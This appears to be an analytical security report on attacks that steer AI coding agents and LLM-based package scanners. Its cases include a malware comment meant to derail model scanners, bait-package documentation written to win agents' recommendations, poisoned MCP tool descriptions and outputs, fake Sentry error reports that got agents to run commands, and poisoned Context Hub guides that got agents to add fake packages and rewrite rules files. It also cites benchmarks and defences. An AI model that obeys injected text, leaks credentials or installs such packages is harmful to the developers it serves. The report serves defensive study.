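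The PyPI attack wave that most security companies call Hades began with 37 malicious files across 19 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026). A day later, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* listed 23 more package versions. The malware downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run a large, heavily disguised file that stole passwords, cloud keys and publishing credentials. In some packages, this happened every time Python started. In six bioinformatics packages, the trigger was inside a compiled component, so a reviewer who read only the Python source would have missed it.

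The JavaScript file opened with a long comment addressed to language models, containing fake system instructions and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Raj's analysis for the company Endor Labs, *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), found that the comment filled the first 99 lines and that the malware was on line 101. A model reading from the top would therefore read the weapons text before the malware.

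Security companies disagree about what the attackers wanted the model to do. Socket concluded that the comment was meant to trigger safety refusals and disrupt the analysis. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, also describes it as an attempt to provoke refusals. StepSecurity, however, describes instructions to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report, and Zscaler repeats this description. Different versions of the malware can't easily explain the disagreement, because StepSecurity and Raj both examined version 0.8.101 of the package `ensmallen`. The comment is long enough that it could have contained both kinds of text. The refusal theory has more support and better explains the weapons material, which would be unnecessary in a request for a clean verdict.

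None of these companies names a scanner that the comment fooled. Socket published its AI scanner's correct analysis of one malicious package from the wave, `langchain-core-mcp`. That package didn't include the JavaScript file with the comment, so the analysis isn't evidence that the scanner can resist such text.

Socket judged that the comment was "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines code without running it. Pattern rules, behaviour rules, tests for the unusual randomness of encrypted data, and tools that decode disguised code all still worked. Socket considered the trick practical only against simple systems that rely on a language model first and don't clearly mark the file as untrusted. The quick response to the bioinformatics packages supports this. Endor Labs reported all six to PyPI, which quarantined them within half an hour of publication. Raj points to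 several clues that don't depend on a model's assessment of the file. For example, the attackers uploaded the packages with a JavaScript program instead of a normal Python publishing tool, and the projects' source repositories had no matching releases.

The wider campaign also undermined signed provenance. In May 2026, attackers got their code to run inside the build system of TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries. They took a token from the system's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish. Within six minutes they had published 84 malicious files across 42 packages, all with valid provenance. In June, attackers used a Red Hat engineer's account to publish 96 malicious versions of 32 packages in a similar way. The signatures correctly identified the build system that produced the packages, but the attackers had influenced that system.

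### PromptMink: persuading the coding agent

A package can also influence the coding agent without misleading a scanner. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, April 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for developers of cryptocurrency software.

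The attackers used separate bait and payload packages. A bait package such as `@solana-launchpad/sdk` offered useful cryptocurrency functions and had no malicious code of its own. Most of its many dependencies were popular and harmless, but one was a payload package that stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed one payload package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. The bait could therefore keep building a good reputation even when npm removed a payload.

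The bait packages also had documentation that praised them at length. Pezo suggests the real targets may have been coding agents looking for a package that exactly fits their task. In February 2026, a change to an automated cryptocurrency trading program added a bait package, and the project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author. A month earlier, an agent on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had written that the same package had a function it needed.

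This evidence is suggestive but weak. Human developers also like detailed documentation, and attackers who write with a language model, as these apparently did, may produce plenty of it without meaning to appeal to coding agents. The record of the February change doesn't show whether Claude found the package or a person asked for it. But Pezo rightly points out that attackers can now test documentation on the same model their victims use and revise it until the model recommends the package. They can't easily do this with a human developer they hope to fool.

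According to Pezo, PromptMink used documentation that made a package look like the best choice for the job the user had requested. The agent was still trying to do that job, but it relied on false claims about the package. Unlike prompt injection, this didn't depend on the model obeying a stranger's instruction, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would find nothing. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in documentation could make the same mistake, because it has to believe some of what it reads about packages to choose one.

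A scanner is a better defence here if it checks dependencies, because the bait package's own files may contain no malware. Pezo shows Google's Gemini, connected to ReversingLabs' scanner through MCP, advising a user against the bait package. This was a single demonstration by the scanner's vendor, after its researchers had identified the campaign, but it shows how outside evidence can correct a favourable impression an agent got from the documentation.

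### What the calling agent receives

That correction depends on an accurate scanner. Suppose the agent in the date-library example queries the scanner about a malicious package, and text in the package causes the scanner's model to label it "safe". The agent reports that verdict to the developer and installs the package, as its rules file requires.

The agent received only a short verdict from a source that its developer had told it to trust, while the misleading text stayed on the scanner company's servers. Screening the agent's tool outputs for injected instructions wouldn't help, because the verdict contained none, and a more careful model would have little reason to doubt it. The mistake may also spread, because scanners often answer from stored results. Every agent that asks about the same package version could get the same wrong answer until someone corrects it.

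A refusal can be just as harmful if the scanner's software treats it as a clean result. Zscaler therefore recommends that a scanner escalate any file its model refuses to analyse, and never clear it. Toda and Mori similarly propose that analyses that repeatedly time out go to a human reviewer, with the partial results attached. Scanners should also escalate files they skip because of their size. The agent benefits only if the scanner's answer distinguishes "analysed, nothing found" from "not fully analysed". An install gate, a control outside the model, can then block the package in the second case.

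Missing verdicts are easier to handle than false ones, because software can detect that an analysis didn't finish. To prevent false verdicts, Zscaler and StepSecurity advise scanner companies to strictly separate package contents from the model's instructions. This is worth doing, but current models can't fully separate the two.

Removing irrelevant text before the model reads the file may be more reliable. Deleting comments would have removed the Hades text without changing what the program does. It wouldn't have removed the string in `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, which was part of the code, not a comment. A tool like CASHEWS, which keeps only statements that could affect a risky operation, should also drop an unused string. Attackers could respond by putting persuasive words into names and strings that the malware uses, which is one reason CASHEWS also shortens long ones.

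Scanner companies can also prevent the model's verdict from overriding other evidence. If a pattern rule finds disguised code that runs at startup, or a test run shows the package sending passwords to an unknown server, the scanner should keep that finding even if the model classifies the package as safe. This causes some false alarms that someone has to review, because some harmless packages also contain disguised code.

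## How text in a tool output can redirect the agent

A scanner's report on the date library might contain a maintenance score of 0.80, a sentence recommending a newer version, and the opening paragraph of the library's documentation. The model receives all of this as one tool output, even though the scanner's software computed the score, the scanner company wrote the recommendation, and the library's author wrote the documentation. If an intruder has broken into the scanner's server, they may have written any part of the output.

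### Who wrote the output

A package's author can influence a computed score, for example by releasing updates regularly, but can't choose the text that accompanies it. The agent may act on a wrong score, but the score isn't an instruction.

Text written by the scanner company can include instructions to the agent. By connecting the scanner, the developer has in effect given the company permission to advise the agent on packages. That permission doesn't cover a request to read private files, because reading them has nothing to do with judging a package.

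Text that a tool relays from outsiders, such as a package's documentation, a bug report or an error message from another service, carries no such permission, even if the tool's operator is honest.

These origins often mix within a single sentence. When a finding says that an install script runs a certain command, the scanner company wrote the sentence, but the package author wrote the command it quotes. If the scanner uses a language model to summarise packages, the package author's text may influence the summary without being quoted in it. The agent receives the finished text, usually with no record of who wrote which part.

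None of these distinctions help if the server is malicious or compromised, because whoever controls it can write the numbers as well as the prose. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a post for the security company CyberArk, describes a demonstration with a calculator tool. The tool's description was harmless, but when the agent called it, it returned an error message with a request for the contents of a private key file. The model treated this as an ordinary problem to fix, so it read the file with another tool and called the calculator again with the contents included. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so the user had no reason to be suspicious.

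In a variation, the tool's code was harmless too. It passed on whatever a remote weather service returned, and the hostile message came from that service. Someone who reviewed the tool's code and description would have found nothing wrong. A test run might also have shown no problem, because the service could withhold the message until certain conditions were met.

An error message is a good disguise for injected instructions because a competent agent is supposed to act on errors. The MCP specification recommends passing errors to the model so that it can respond to them. Kosman gives no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how often it does.

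The compromise of Trivy in March 2026 showed that attackers can take over a widely used scanner, although they did not use it for prompt injection. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from the company that maintains Trivy, traces the attack to a configuration mistake that exposed an access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub Action, the component that runs Trivy in build pipelines. A version tag is a label that its owner can point to different code, so pipelines that had used the same tag for years ran the attackers' code without their users changing anything.

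The malicious script in the GitHub Action was 204 lines long. Roughly the first half stole passwords and keys, and the second half ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua doesn't report any false verdicts or text aimed at AI agents, and the attackers apparently targeted Trivy because build pipelines hold so many secrets. But with that much control, they could also have altered the scan results. Trivy's maintainers contained the attack in about three hours, but the attackers still had some access and published more malicious versions three days later.

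OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes a related incident in which someone added malicious code to two versions of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor on OpenVSX, a public marketplace. The code tried to run AI tools on the developer's machine with a prompt to collect sensitive information and publish it in a GitHub repository. The malware gave the prompt directly, in the user's place, so this wasn't an injection through a tool output. But the incident shows that some attackers already see a developer's coding agent as a convenient way to find secrets.

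### Poisoned tool descriptions

A server's operator can also put hostile text in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with a tool that added two numbers. The agent in Cursor followed instructions in the description to read a configuration file and a private key, then pass them to the tool in an extra argument. Users typically see only a simplified version of a tool's description, so they can easily miss such instructions.

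In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server again offered a tool for adding numbers, but the tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool didn't have to run, because its description was already in the context. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) point out in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* that agents typically load descriptions as privileged, system-level text.

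That may be why poisoned descriptions seem harder for models to resist. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models without added defences. On three sets of attacks in web pages and other retrieved content, the models resisted at least 92.78%. On two sets of attacks involving MCP tools, mostly through poisoned descriptions and similar tricks, they resisted averages of 62.10% and 75.86%. The attacks differed in more than their location, so the comparison is only rough.

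The model reads a tool's whole definition, so checking only the description isn't enough. Kosman put hostile text in different parts of a definition and loaded it in Cursor. Text in an extra field that the tool didn't need, or in the name of an argument, was enough to redirect the model. Cursor rejected a definition that had hostile text where a data type belonged, which suggests that ordinary format checks can stop some of these attacks.

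A developer can review and approve a tool's description before the agent calls the tool, but can't do the same for its output. A malicious operator may still change the description after approval, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". To prevent this, the company recommends that the host store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved text and check it before each use.

Outputs are also open to more attackers than tool descriptions are. An outsider normally has to break into the scanner company to change its tool description, but any package author may be able to get text into an output that quotes the package.

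### How much an output can carry

The form of the output limits what an attacker can do with it. Suppose a scanner returns five scores, much like Socket's, each between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01. Each score has 101 possible values, so the number of possible answers is

101⁵ ≈ 10.5 billion

and the most information one answer can carry is

5 × log₂(101) ≈ 33.3 bits.

An ordinary keyboard can produce 95 different characters, including the space, so each character can carry about 6.6 bits. Five scores therefore have room for about five typed characters, too few to spell "ignore". A 2,000-character excerpt from a package's documentation can carry about 13,000 bits, enough for detailed instructions with a plausible explanation.

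The 33 bits are also a generous estimate of what a package's author controls, because the author can't set the scores freely. The model will also read them as scores, whatever their values. But even a one-bit verdict of "safe" or "malicious" can do harm, since the agent may install malware if the verdict is wrong. Free text can mislead the agent about the question it asked, as numbers can, but it can also introduce a completely different task.

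*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) bases a defence on this difference. According to the paper, tools often return more data than the agent needs, and injected text is often in the extra data. The data the agent does need usually has a strict format. A release date, for example, has four digits for the year and two each for the month and day, so an instruction to upload a file doesn't fit the format.

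This works only if software outside the model enforces the format. A compromised server could return a paragraph in a field called "score", and unless the host rejects it, the model will read it. Some useful information doesn't fit a strict format. If the agent refuses a package, the developer will want to know why, and the explanation may have to mention a file name or command that the package's author chose. A scanner can reduce the exposure by returning a code from a fixed list of findings, and ordinary software can then turn that code into a sentence.

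### From one output to the next action

Zhao and colleagues describe the agent loop in a few lines of notation. At step *t*, the agent has a history *H*ₜ, a list of messages that each have a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. If the agent calls a tool with a query *q*, the tool returns an output *o*, and the program around the model appends it:

*o* = tool(*q*)

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ · (tool, *o*)

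The dot means "followed by". If *M* is the model, its next action is

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*H*ₜ₊₁).

If an attacker adds text δ to the tool output *o*, the program appends *o* ⊕ δ to the history instead of *o*. The model then uses this history, including δ, to choose its next action.

In the date-library example, *o* is the scanner's report. The developer's request is part of *H*ₜ and has no separate place in the formula. *M* processes the request and the report together, and either can affect whether the next action is an installation, a question, or something the developer never asked for. The choice of action is also usually partly random, so the same injected text can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

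A conventional program would store the report's risk score as a number, and code written in advance would determine what to do if the number was too low. Nothing in the report could add to that code. An agent is useful partly because it doesn't need such code and can respond sensibly to a report that nobody anticipated. But this means the text that informs the agent about the package also helps determine what the agent does next.

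Earlier outputs stay in the history, so text from the scanner's report can still influence the model many steps later, when the agent may have access to files or tools it hadn't used before. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can also spread an unsafe command over several outputs, so that no single one looks dangerous. A check that examines each output separately could miss it.

### Role markers

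The "tool" role should identify the scanner's report to the model as outside data, and an attacker normally can't forge the markers that separate roles. However, the model may not use those markers to tell the roles apart.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal states of four open models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles, including user and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role a word belongs to from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

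The team then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers. The probes still assigned "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%. These models internally represented text that sounded like a user in much the same way as text from a user, whatever its marker.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this affects what agents do. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against five of six OpenAI models, and in 26% against the sixth, the smallest open model. When they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on all six. In a related test with harmful chat requests, success fell from 61% to 10% when they rewrote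 the imitation to keep its argument but remove its style, so the style mattered much more than the argument.

In another experiment, the team presented the same upload command in 212 ways and made 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 2% where the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% where it rated the command most like user text. Sometimes simply stating that the text came from the user was enough to raise the probe's estimate.

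Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks rather than by perceiving who is speaking. Their experiments strongly support the claim that role markers don't reliably control these models, but a model that is confused about the source of an instruction could still resist it by working out that uploading secrets has nothing to do with summarising a web page. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks were on models from 2025. Stronger current models may distinguish the roles more clearly.

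### Training models to rank instructions

In addition to using the markers, AI companies train models to give some roles priority over others. OpenAI trains its models to rank the system's instructions highest, followed by the developer's, the user's and finally the tool's. (The developer here is the company that builds an application on the model, not the programmer using a coding agent.) OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a chain of command for reconciling instructions. Anthropic similarly lists the "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh as Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users, but not tools.

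The ranking applies mainly when instructions conflict. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the original 2024 training method taught models to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that weren't. This is more flexible than ignoring all tool instructions, but it requires the model to detect conflicts. If the developer asks for a date library and a tool output contains a suggestion to run another command, the two don't openly conflict. The developer never prohibited the command and may not have anticipated it.

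The model also has to learn to rank text by its marker, not by what the text claims. An example in *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this training, contains a fake system instruction with a higher priority number than the real one and a demand for a secret PIN. OpenAI reports that well-designed training tasks make its models more resistant to injections in tool outputs.

Models vary widely in how well they follow the ranking. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions in *IH-Benchmark*. When a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions, the models upheld the system's instructions 84.6% of the time on average. When text in a tool output conflicted with the user's task, they upheld the task 69.6% of the time. In the coding scenarios, the conflicting text was in a README file that a tool returned while examining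 a repository, which is close to a scanner quoting a package's documentation.

Among the 12 configurations McCauley and colleagues report in detail, scores on the tool scenarios ranged from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The perfect score covers over 1,800 scenarios with five runs each, which shows that training can make a model follow the ranking very consistently. But the scenarios used fixed texts delivered in four ways, so the score doesn't rule out failure against an attacker who studies the model and keeps revising the text.

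Explaining the ranking in the prompt helps somewhat. In McCauley and colleagues' tool scenarios, average compliance rose from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with a detailed one, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which stating the ranking helped little. McCauley and colleagues' larger gain probably reflects newer models and a more specific warning, but many failures remained in both cases.

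An operating system enforces a hard boundary when it checks a program's permissions before letting it open a file, and no wording in the request can change the result. A trained ranking, by contrast, is a tendency of the same model that reads the attacker's text. Training can make that tendency very strong, but nobody can test it against every possible text.

Four or five ranks may also be too few. A scanner's own verdict and a quotation from a malicious package both have the rank "tool", though the developer has good reason to trust the verdict more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes any number of privilege levels, which the program around the model could assign to each instruction according to its source. This would help with a scanner's report only if the scanner delivered its own advice and the package's text in separate fields rather than in one string.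 The proposal also puts the levels in the prompt as text, so they work only if the model follows them.

### Instructions the agent should follow

Some defences try to make agents ignore every instruction in a tool output. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reproduces a defence prompt that tells the agent to follow only the user's direct instructions and none that appear in tool outputs, whatever their format.

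If agents had to disregard every instruction in a tool output, many tools would stop working properly. Installers often print the command that would fix a problem, and websites ask visitors to enter a code from an email. SafeDep designed its server to include an instruction in each response to guide the agent. The agent could still use SafeDep's verdict as information, but it would have to disregard the instruction, even an instruction not to install a malicious package.

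Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found this problem in models that other researchers' training methods had made more resistant to injection. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The original model retrieved a verification code with its tools and completed the change. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Both training methods the team examined caused such failures. The training had done much to discourage the models from following instructions in tool outputs and little to encourage them to act on useful ones.

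The team proposes a better goal. Let *c* be a normal context and *c̃* the same context with injected text added. The defended model should behave on *c̃* as the original model behaves on *c*:

*B*_defended(*c̃*) ≡ *B*_original(*c*)

Under this definition, the agent can still follow helpful guidance, but the attacker's addition should make no difference. Researchers can measure this because they inserted the text and still have the clean version. An agent at work has only *c̃*, without a record of which words, if any, an attacker added.

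The agent also can't tell whether text is hostile by checking whether the text influenced its decision. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, retrieved material is useless unless it affects the answer, so good evidence and hostile text both change what the agent does. For example, a warning that the date library contains malware should change the agent's plan completely.

Some detectors therefore consider what an instruction is for. The rules in *AgentWatcher* (2026) exempt instructions that the agent needs for the user's task. They also treat text as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice when the user asked to read Alice's email. The second rule makes more sense for a colleague's email than for a package, because a developer who asks for a summary of a library's documentation has named the source without agreeing to follow its author's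 instructions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) includes tool outputs with safe, helpful instructions in its data, so that a detector can't do well by flagging everything that sounds like a command.

An agent reading a package scanner's output could reasonably judge an instruction by both its source and its subject. It would accept advice about versions only if the advice came from the scanner itself, and it would reject a request to send a private key somewhere, whoever wrote it. However, the agent often has reliable information only about the subject.

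### What can happen to the developer

The report on the date library may contain hostile text, either because it quotes the package's author or because someone has compromised the scanner. The mildest-looking outcome is that the agent makes a wrong decision, such as installing a package it should have rejected, rejecting a good one, or skipping another check because the text made it seem unnecessary. The developer asked for a library and gets one, so nothing in the agent's behaviour looks strange. But if the package is malicious, its code may soon be running on the developer's machine.

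Models seem especially weak against text in a tool output that tells them to misreport what the tool found. In McCauley and colleagues' scenarios, they resisted such instructions only 45.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.9% when the text was meant to prevent a tool call that the task required. These averages include many weaker models, and the best ones did far better. A filter that looks for dangerous commands would have little to detect in either case, because the agent's mistake is in what it reports or leaves out.

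Injected text may lead a coding agent to take unwanted actions that go beyond the question about the package. If the agent has shell access, it could run programs, delete files or change settings while it also adds the library. Zhao and colleagues list unauthorised payments, wider permissions for the agent and lasting changes to its configuration among attackers' goals. If an agent loads a rules file whenever it starts, a change to that file would affect it again in later sessions, after the original report had left its context.

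Models in *IH-Benchmark* resisted requests to take unauthorised actions 77.7% of the time on average, more often than they resisted requests to misreport. In one test, the text asked the agent to close other customers' support tickets, and models refused 94.0% of the time. A request like this is easier to recognise because it clearly has nothing to do with the user's task. Software outside the model can also detect and block such an action much more easily than a subtly wrong judgement.

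The remaining outcome is a data leak. An agent's context may contain source code, internal addresses or passwords, and the agent can often read more from disk. Every call to an outside tool sends some data in its arguments. If hostile text leads the model to treat a later scanner query as needing more than a package's name and version, the agent may include this private data. In both Kosman's and Invariant Labs' demonstrations, the agent sent the private key in an argument to a tool with an ordinary purpose.

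Dong and colleagues tested a version of this in which the agent makes only the call it was meant to make. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer as a tool call. An untrusted memo in the context claimed that the call required those details. An explicit policy restricted the use of these details in 90 of the 120 sessions, and the models still disclosed protected details in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The test was small, and the team recorded the proposed calls without sending them, so no data leaked.

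A leak like this can be hard for the developer to notice. They approved the tool, the call is valid, and the agent may report only that the library is ready in its final message. A confirmation step doesn't necessarily help. In Invariant Labs' test, Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call, but even the expanded view didn't show the private key.

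## Documented cases of agents acting on hostile text

In June 2026, the company Tenet Security showed that a stranger could get coding agents to run a command by filing a false error report with Sentry, a service that websites and apps use to record crashes. When a page fails in a visitor's browser, it reports the failure to Sentry using a key called a DSN, which any visitor can read in the page's code. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them. But anyone who copies the key can report a crash that never happened and choose the error message, the tags and most other fields.

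Sentry's MCP server lets a coding agent read error reports directly. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a false report includes a command to run, presented as Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report, treats the command as part of the fix and runs it with npx, an npm tool that downloads and runs a package. In Tenet's tests, the package was Tenet's own and ran with all the developer's permissions.

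Sentry's server only returned text. The agent did the damage with a different tool, the shell, so a security review of the Sentry connection alone could easily have missed the danger.

### What Tenet's numbers count

Tenet searched websites' code and public indexes and found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let an outsider plant a report, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. Of these, 71 were on a list of the million most popular websites. Tenet didn't establish that each organisation had an agent that read Sentry's reports, or that the agent could run commands. Sentry's customers are supposed to put the key in their pages, so the total probably reflects how long Tenet searched more than how many organisations are at risk.

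If, for illustration, one in ten of the 2,388 organisations had an agent with both kinds of access, the attack could work at about 239 of them, and only if someone there asked the agent about the false report.

More than 100 agents ran Tenet's test package. They worked for real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, although Tenet calls this "controlled testing". Tenet could count them because the package contacted its server when it ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes the same figure as more than 100 real-world targets, so it is unclear whether the figure counts agents or organisations. Either way, it is the most informative of Tenet's numbers because it concerns agents doing ordinary work on people's machines. It doesn't give a success rate, because an agent that read the report and ignored the command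 would have sent Tenet nothing.

The reported success rate of 85% has the weakest support. Infosecurity Magazine and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* give it as a combined rate for several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, while Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it for Claude Code alone. None of the three sources gives the number of attempts Tenet made or the models the agents used. An 85% rate would be much weaker evidence if it came from 20 attempts than if it came from 2,000.

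Tenet also told the agents, in system prompts and other standing instructions, to ignore untrusted data, but they still ran the command. Tenet, whose business is securing AI agents, concludes that such an attack can now be stopped only in the running agent. Its headline claim that nothing catches the attack is overstated. Tenet has released settings for Cursor and Claude Code that make the agent ask a person before running a command that came from an outside tool, and at least one agent recognised a false report without those settings.

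### A company that received a false report

On June 3, an engineer at Nutrient, a document-software company, noticed an unfamiliar alert in the company's Sentry system. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* describes a message written like a maintenance manual entry, which said that no code needed to change and that the reader should run a diagnostic program first. The message included the output of an earlier diagnosis, supposedly three days old and due for renewal. The program was in an npm package whose name differed by one letter from a name that Sentry uses.

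Part of the report was clearly written for a machine. The attacker had filled its tags with text resembling an agent's permission settings, which claimed that a certain kind of command was allowed and that there was no need to search the code. Nobody at Nutrient had granted any such permission, but anyone with the public key can fill in those fields.

The engineer searched the web for the package and found nothing, which was odd for a program supposedly failing in production. He asked his coding agent to look into the suggested command. The agent refused to run the command, identified the package as a suspicious imitation and warned him not to run the command either.

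This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one Tenet describes, because the engineer was already puzzled and directed the agent to the command itself. An agent told to clear a list of errors encounters the same command partway through a job, when running a diagnostic seems to advance the task.

The package had no install script, so a scanner that looked only for install scripts would have missed it, and npm's new default of skipping them would not have stopped it. The harmful code was in the program that npx starts, which printed a reassuring report about the computer while sending the computer's environment variables to an outside server. The program also looked for signs of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding assistants, so whoever wrote it wanted to know whether an agent had run it.

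The package was probably Tenet's. It labelled its traffic as a security scan and included Tenet's name, which Nutrient took for a disguise. But HEAL Security reports that Tenet's test package used the same label, and Tenet told Sentry about its findings on the day Nutrient noticed the alert. A criminal could have copied both the method and the label, but this seems less likely.

If the package was Tenet's, the test was more intrusive than some accounts suggest. HEAL Security says Tenet's package checked which sensitive files and settings existed and sent back only limited information about them. Nutrient, which analyzed its copy without running it, found the program would send the full contents of every environment variable, including any passwords stored there. For credential files, the program appeared to send only their presence and size, not their contents. OSV's *Malicious code in @sentry-internal-sdk/profiling-node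 (npm)* (2026), a malware-database entry from the following week, describes another imitation of Sentry's software that copied all the environment variables and sent them to the same server.

Nutrient evidently hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Its security team treated the alert as an attack, reported the packages to npm and published tools for finding them on other companies' systems. By then npm had replaced a second package from the same group with a harmless placeholder, but the one in Nutrient's alert was still available. An agent that looked it up in a malware database that day might well have gotten no results.

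### Sentry's reply

Sentry acknowledged Tenet's report the day it arrived but declined to make a fundamental change. According to The Next Web, Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter that blocks one specific string from the attack. An attacker who reworded the attack would get past this filter. Sentry suggested that the companies behind the models were better placed to handle the problem.

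Sentry has a point about incoming reports, as Nutrient explains. A service that records crashes in visitors' browsers has to accept messages from unknown computers. It could require a cryptographic signature on each message, but the page would need the signing key, which a visitor could copy as easily as the DSN. Checking which website a report comes from stops only careless attackers, because a program outside the browser can send a report under any website's name.

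The defence is less convincing for the reports Sentry sends to agents. Sentry knows which fields outsiders can fill in and which text it wrote itself, even if it can't tell a false report from a true one. Nutrient wants tools of this kind to label the two kinds of text, and wants the software around the model to keep the labels. Labels wouldn't stop every attack, since they often have little effect on models, but ordinary software could use them to enforce rules, such as refusing to run a command that appears only in a field outsiders can fill in.

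Outsiders can also submit hostile text through other services. Support systems accept text from customers, and issue trackers accept it from anyone with an account. Callahan cites a VentureBeat report that Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira, which also handle alerts and bug reports, show the same pattern as Sentry.

### Poisoned documentation in Context Hub

Hostile instructions need less justification in documentation than in a false error report, because an agent reads documentation in order to follow it. A false error report has to make running an unfamiliar program look like part of fixing a bug.

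Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives coding agents instructions for using other companies' services. The computer scientist Andrew Ng introduced it with the idea that coding agents could use it to share what they learn. Volunteers submit documents on GitHub, the project's maintainers accept or reject them, and agents fetch the accepted ones through an MCP server. In March 2026, Shmueli tested what would happen if the maintainers accepted a malicious document (*“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great*).

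Shmueli wrote two fake guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each had instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist, and its sample code used the package as though it were a normal part of the job. Each also had instructions for the agent to add the package to `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code's file of project rules.

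Claude Code then set up a project from each guide, using three sizes of Claude model at four effort settings. There were ten runs of each combination, 240 in all. A script checked the resulting files for the package's name. The table shows how many of the 40 runs for each model and guide produced files containing the name.

| Model | Guide | Added the false package | Changed the rules file | Warned the developer |
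|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku | Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest model, added the package every time and never mentioned anything odd. Opus, the largest, never added it. Even a model that did so in 3.7% of runs would have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 runs without a failure,

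(1 − 0.037)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the result is good evidence that Opus seldom falls for these two documents, though not that it never would.

In some runs, Sonnet warned the developer about the package but added it anyway. A developer who reads the warning can still remove the package, but an automated process that only installs what is on the list would install it. More effort seemed to help, as Sonnet added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones.

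Opus did worse with the rules file. On the Stripe guide, it never installed the false package but wrote it into the project's rules in 15 of 40 runs. This happened in 5 of 20 runs at the lower effort settings and 10 of 20 at the higher ones, so extra effort didn't prevent it. It never happened with the Plaid guide. Shmueli suggests that a false package may seem more plausible next to a service as widely used as Stripe, but notes that the two guides also differed in structure, so the comparison isn't controlled.

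A changed rules file could matter more than a changed list of packages. Developers normally save the rules file with the rest of the project, so colleagues receive it too, and their agents may read the new rule as the project's own policy. By then, nothing connects the rule to the document it came from. Shmueli's test showed that agents write the rule down. It did not show whether a later agent would obey it, because the test restored the project to its original state before each run. Shmueli nonetheless presents the spread from one developer to the next as proven.

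The test design also made the agents more obedient than they might have been. Their system prompt told them to follow the setup steps in the documentation, and the developer's request for the Stripe project repeated this, so an agent that installed the package was doing roughly what it had been told. Many developers give such instructions, so the test isn't unrealistic, but it measures whether an agent notices a suspicious instruction in a trusted source more than whether it obeys a stranger.

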